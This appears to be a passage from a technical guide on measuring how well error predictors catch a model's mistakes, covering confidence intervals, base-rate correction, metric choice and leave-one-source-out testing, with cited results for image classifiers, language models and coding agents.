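When the model's output is text, the engineer has to decide beforehand what counts as catching an error. Belikova and Rykov scored one prediction against four ways of marking the false part of an answer: by character, word, named entity or sentence. The score ranged from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on the marking.

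### Sorting the errors

For an image classifier, a reviewer could use these categories.

| Kind | How to recognize it |
|---|---|
| Mislabelled | The label is wrong and the model's answer is right |
| Ambiguous | Reviewers disagree, or more than one answer fits |
| Degraded input | Blur, noise, darkness or an obstruction hides the evidence |
| Unfamiliar object | The true class was not in the training data |
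| Rare subgroup | A familiar class in a form with few training examples |
| Look-alike confusion | A clear, common example of a class that resembles another |

Some errors fit several rows, so reviewers need a fixed order of precedence. Mislabelled cases should come first, because they aren't the model's mistakes and don't belong in the catch rate.

As with errors on the training set, software can't reliably do this sorting. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of 400,000 scanned documents whose wrong labels follow consistent patterns, because nobody had specified the boundaries between the categories. A model trained on these labels learns the same patterns and confidently gives the wrong answers. Programs that look for disagreement between model and label then miss many of the labelling errors, so people have to review the documents.

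Confidence scores don't separate the other kinds well either. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studies classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. The classifiers' scores for low-confidence mistakes on familiar classes overlapped with their scores for unfamiliar objects.

### How many errors of each kind

Splitting the errors by kind leaves few in each group. If the predictor catches 20 of 25, the catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 91%. That range is the 95% Wilson interval. For a share p of n errors caught, with z = 1.96, its limits are

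[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar interval, p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If the predictor catches all 25 errors, that interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 87% to 100%.

The last column below shows how many random inputs someone would have to label to find that many errors of one kind, if the base model errs on 2% of inputs and a tenth of its errors are of that kind.

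| Errors caught | 95% Wilson interval | Labelled inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% | 5,000 |
| 20 of 25 | 61% to 91% | 12,500 |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 50,000 |
| 320 of 400 | 76% to 84% | 200,000 |

A cheaper method is to label extra inputs from the groups of interest, such as night-time photographs, and measure the predictor's catch rate on each group. The engineer then estimates each group's share of the errors from a smaller random sample and combines these shares with the catch rates, as in the mixture example. The extra inputs must not come from cases the predictor flagged, since that would inflate its catch rate.

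*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) shows how breaking results down into smaller groups makes estimates less precise. It tests alarms for changes in the inputs to safety classifiers, and reports that 694 of 800 trials were valid detections, with a Wilson interval of 84% to 89%. In the worst combination of classifier and change, 13 of 40 trials were invalid, and the same formula gives a wider interval of 20% to 48% for that rate.

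Small groups can also make a ranking of kinds of mistake unreliable. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) inserts false figures into a chain of language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 48 of 49 false percentages, 188 of 270 false dollar amounts and 15 of 27 false large numbers. The paper calls dollar amounts the hardest, although large numbers had the lowest catch rate. The intervals for those two overlap (64% to 75% and 37% to 72%), so the test doesn't show which is harder. Percentages were clearly easier, with an interval of 89% to nearly 100%.

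Comparing two methods on the same errors takes fewer cases. Suppose the predictor catches 20 of 25 errors and softmax confidence catches 14. The intervals for their catch rates overlap, but the engineer can look at just the errors that only one method caught. If there are six of these and the predictor caught them all, two equally good methods would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time.

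### Correcting for the base rate

Training data with too many errors inflates the predicted probabilities. The Bayes' rule correction from *HaloProbe* works for any training base rate, and is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of an error divided by the probability of a correct answer:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (deployment odds / training odds)

Suppose half the training examples were errors and the base model errs on 2% of inputs in deployment. The training odds of an error are then 1, and the deployment odds are 0.02/0.98, or 1/49. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, so the corrected odds are 9/49, or about 0.184. This is a probability of 0.184/1.184, or about 0.155.

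| Original score | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 0.90 | 0.155 |
| 0.98 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.669 |

*DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) uses the same relation to set thresholds. Its ideal detector rejects the model's answer to an input when similar inputs are more than γ times as common among errors as among correct cases, or equivalently, when the odds of an error exceed γ times the base-rate odds.

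Like weighting errors in the loss, the correction doesn't change the ideal ranking, so flagging the top 5% of inputs catches the same errors as before. If the predictor gave a look-alike confusion a score of 0.05, the correction lowers it to about 0.001, but the same inputs still rank above it.

The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the error rate in deployment is estimated. Ten errors in 500 labelled inputs give an estimated rate of 2%, with an interval of 1.1% to 3.6%. Over that interval, the corrected value of a 0.9 score ranges from 0.09 to 0.25.

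It also assumes that training and deployment differ only in how common errors are, not in the mix of kinds. If the mix differs, each kind of input may need its own correction. Suppose a predictor trained on data that is half errors gives a blurred image and a sharp image the same score, 0.9. In use, the base model gets 20% of blurred images and 1% of sharp images wrong, so the corrected probabilities of error are 0.69 for the blurred image and 0.08 for the sharp one. Separate corrections change how images from different groups rank against each other, but not the ranking within a group, so they can't help the predictor find the errors among the sharp images.

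Khan and Misri found that adjusting all of a model's probabilities with one setting can make its calibration worse. Their text model was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with many options and underconfident by 5 points on questions with three to five, and these errors largely cancelled out in the average. Using one setting raised the overall calibration error from 0.073 to 0.173, while using a separate setting for each group lowered it to 0.039.

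### Why AUPR-Error does not compare across datasets

In the toy ranking of ten examples, AUPR-Error fell when errors became rarer, because precision depends on the base rate. If the base rate is π and a threshold catches a share t of the errors and flags a share f of the correct cases, then

precision = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

Suppose a predictor catches 80% of the model's errors and flags 10% of its correct cases on each of two datasets. If the model errs on 20% of the first dataset and 2% of the second, 67% of the flagged cases are errors in the first but only 14% in the second.

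The base rate also matters when an engineer computes AUPR-Error separately for each kind of mistake, because a rare kind gets a lower value than a common one even if the predictor ranks both equally well. AUROC and the share of errors caught at a fixed false alarm rate don't have this problem. An engineer who needs a precision figure can reweight the correct cases so that every dataset has the same base rate.

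Two base models tested on identical images also have different base rates, because they make different mistakes. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that a method which alters the classifier changes the test set it is scored on. They propose measuring the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds. This rewards both a more accurate classifier and a better ranking.

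### Results for image classifiers

Jaeger and colleagues tested confidence scores on ordinary new images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, corrupted images and new classes. For the new classes, they removed the mistakes on familiar images so that these didn't obscure the result. The table shows the average error rate among accepted answers for softmax confidence and for ConfidNet, the error predictor trained on the base model's own training set.

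| Test images | Softmax confidence | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), ordinary | 6.2% | 14.3% |
| iWildCam, unfamiliar varieties | 7.0% | 14.4% |
| CAMELYON (tissue samples), ordinary | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| CAMELYON, unfamiliar varieties | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.56% | 0.53% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.3% | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from TinyImageNet | 32.1% | 28.5% |

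Lower figures are better, and only those in the same row are comparable. ConfidNet helps on the tissue samples and on one set of new classes, makes little difference on corrupted images, and is far worse on the wildlife photographs. No method from the literature beats softmax confidence across the whole range. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar classes do best on images very unlike the training data, such as house numbers shown to an object classifier, but do worse than softmax confidence on corrupted images and unfamiliar varieties.

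Confident mistakes should be tested separately, because the base model's confidence score gives the least warning of them. Kalita and Singh looked only at predictions with at least 90% confidence, about 600 images per run, of which 15 were misclassified. They found that checking whether the answer stayed the same after slightly altering the image was no better than chance at detecting these errors, with an AUROC of 0.508. The gap between the model's two highest raw scores did better, with an AUROC of 0.773.

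### Results for language models

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, sorted a language model's failed solutions to math problems by resampling. They had the model continue each solution from several points, up to 16 times per point, and counted how many continuations reached the right answer. If no more than about 10% did so from every point, they considered the problem beyond the model's ability. If the success rate fell below that level partway and stayed there, they attributed the failure to a single step. Otherwise, they considered it a near miss.

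They then tested an error predictor trained on the model's hidden states and final-answer labels. With the 8-billion-parameter model, its AUROC for finding wrong answers was 0.81. At a cutoff of 50%, it failed to flag 47% of the near misses, 81% of the solutions that one step had ruined, and about 81% of the problems beyond the model's ability. The predictor therefore did worst on the failures that another attempt from the same point would be least likely to fix.

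A second predictor used the same hidden states but was trained on the success rates of the continuations. It ranked the ruined solutions as more suspicious than the near misses, while the first predictor ranked them the other way around. The two also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal. Still, a predictor can miss errors because of how it was trained, even when the hidden states contain the information needed to detect them.

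### Hard tasks and bad runs

Software agents also fail for different reasons. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) distinguishes tasks that most models fail, models that fail most tasks, and single runs in which a model fails a task it would usually solve. A retry is likely to help only in the last case.

They trained predictors on the first 20 steps of runs by seven models, each of which had tried 500 programming tasks once. The predictors had an AUROC of about 0.62. Ignoring the run and scoring each task by the share of 16 other models that had failed it gave an AUROC of 0.92. A score based only on the task can do this well because over 99% of the pairs behind the AUROC compare runs of different tasks. Within a single task, knowing which model was running predicted failure better (AUROC 0.72) than reading the run did (about 0.60). When the stronger model failed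 and the weaker one succeeded, the predictors ranked the two runs correctly only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026), a related study with a shared author, compares repeated attempts at the same task by the same model. Predictors given the early part of a run had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55 on pairs of these attempts. Stopping a run early saved enough computing to be worthwhile only at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. Prediction was better later in the run and for weaker agents.

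Engineers can still use these predictors to choose which tasks to give to a person or a stronger model, but shouldn't use them to choose which runs to restart. In any system that produces several outputs per input, they can check for the problem by computing AUROC only between right and wrong outputs for the same input.

### Leaving out one source at a time

An engineer who has collected errors from several sources, such as blurred images, attacked images and held-out data, can test whether the predictor handles a kind of mistake it has not trained on:

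1. Train the predictor on all the sources but one.
2. Measure its catch rate on the source left out.
3. Train another predictor on all the sources, with the same total number of errors, and test it on separate examples from that source.
4. Repeat for each source.

A large gap between the two results means the predictor needs training examples of that kind of error. The version trained on the source shows how well the predictor can do when the engineer knows the failure in advance. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) treats a detector fitted to the test corruptions as an upper bound for this reason. Leaving out the natural errors is the most useful test, because it shows how well a predictor trained only on induced or inserted errors would do in use.

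*Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) deals with a similar shortage of examples, but of faults in a particle detector rather than a model's mistakes. It inserts faults from a catalogue into real data and trains a fault finder, leaving out one type of fault at a time. It also tries generic faults, such as particles missing from a random region. The table shows the share of faults caught at a false alarm rate of 1%.

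| Training faults | Types included in training | Types left out |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue only | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| Half catalogue, half generic | 40.3% | 33.8% |
| Generic only | | 35.7% |
| None (a search for unusual deviations) | | 24.7% |

When tested on fault types it had not trained on, the catalogue-trained fault finder did worse than a search that needs no examples of faults. Adding generic faults to its training data lowered its score by about 3 points on known types and raised it by about 16 on new ones, so adding them improves the overall score if more than roughly 15% of the faults in use are of new types. The benefit may be smaller in other settings, because the generic faults and the catalogue here reflect the same broad mechanisms.

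A similar drop occurs with language models. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained a detector to find false claims that two models both accept. Its AUROC was 0.82 on claims from the training datasets and 0.64 to 0.66 on datasets left out of training.

The test should measure whether the predictor flags the new kind of error, not whether it can name that kind. In *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability* (2026), a classifier failed to identify the type of failure left out of training in all 42 cases. A classifier can't give a label that was missing from its training data, so this result is little evidence of whether it would have raised an alarm.

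### Combining sources

Pooling all the errors without weights over-represents the kind that is easiest to produce. Suppose a held-out set yields 250 errors, of which 50 are on degraded inputs and 200 are look-alike confusions, and the engineer adds 4,750 errors from blurred images. Degraded inputs then account for 96% of the errors, up from 20%. Giving each of those 4,800 errors a weight of 1/96 restores the original mix while keeping the variety of the added images. The correct cases on degraded inputs also need weights, so that the weighted error rate on such inputs matches the rate in deployment. The predictor still has only 200 look-alike confusions to learn from, and finding more of them requires more held-out data.

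Every source should also include correct cases, such as altered inputs that the model gets right, or the predictor may learn to recognize the source instead of the error.

Another option is to use several detectors, each suited to a different kind of error. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, recommend this for language models:

- If the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, measures of uncertainty work well.
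- If the model has learned something false, the system needs to check the answer against outside evidence.
- If a misleading word in the question draws the model away from an answer it knows, removing the word and asking again can reveal the mistake.

No single method covers all three. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) describes "stubborn" errors, which a model repeats with high confidence every time, so comparing several of its answers won't reveal them.

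However, false alarms add up when any one detector can flag an output. Three detectors that each flag 2% of correct outputs may together flag up to 6%, so each needs a stricter threshold to keep the total at 2%. In the particle-physics study, adding the search for unusual deviations to the catalogue-trained fault finder raised the catch rate on new fault types from 17.9% to 22.5%. Adding it to the version trained partly on generic faults lowered the rate from 33.8% to 27.1%, probably because the search used up some of the allowed false alarms but caught few faults that this version had missed.

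To decide whether a source is worth including, the engineer can train the predictor with and without it and compare the two versions on natural errors set aside for this purpose. If the engineer uses the final test set to make this choice, the catch rates measured there will be too high.
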